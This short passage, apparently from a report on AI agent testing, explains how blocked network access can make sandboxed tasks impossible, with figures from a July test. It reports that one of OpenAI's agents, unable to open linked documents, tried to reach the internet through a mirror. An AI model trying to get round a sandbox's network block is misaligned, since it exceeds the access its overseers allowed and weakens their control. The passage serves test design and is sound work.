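A blocked connection can also make a task impossible. In May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open. It kept looking for another route and tried to get internet access through the mirror. In the July test, no model had solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks before, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A developer who closes the network should therefore put the necessary files in the sandbox first and check that the task can be done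 without a connection.
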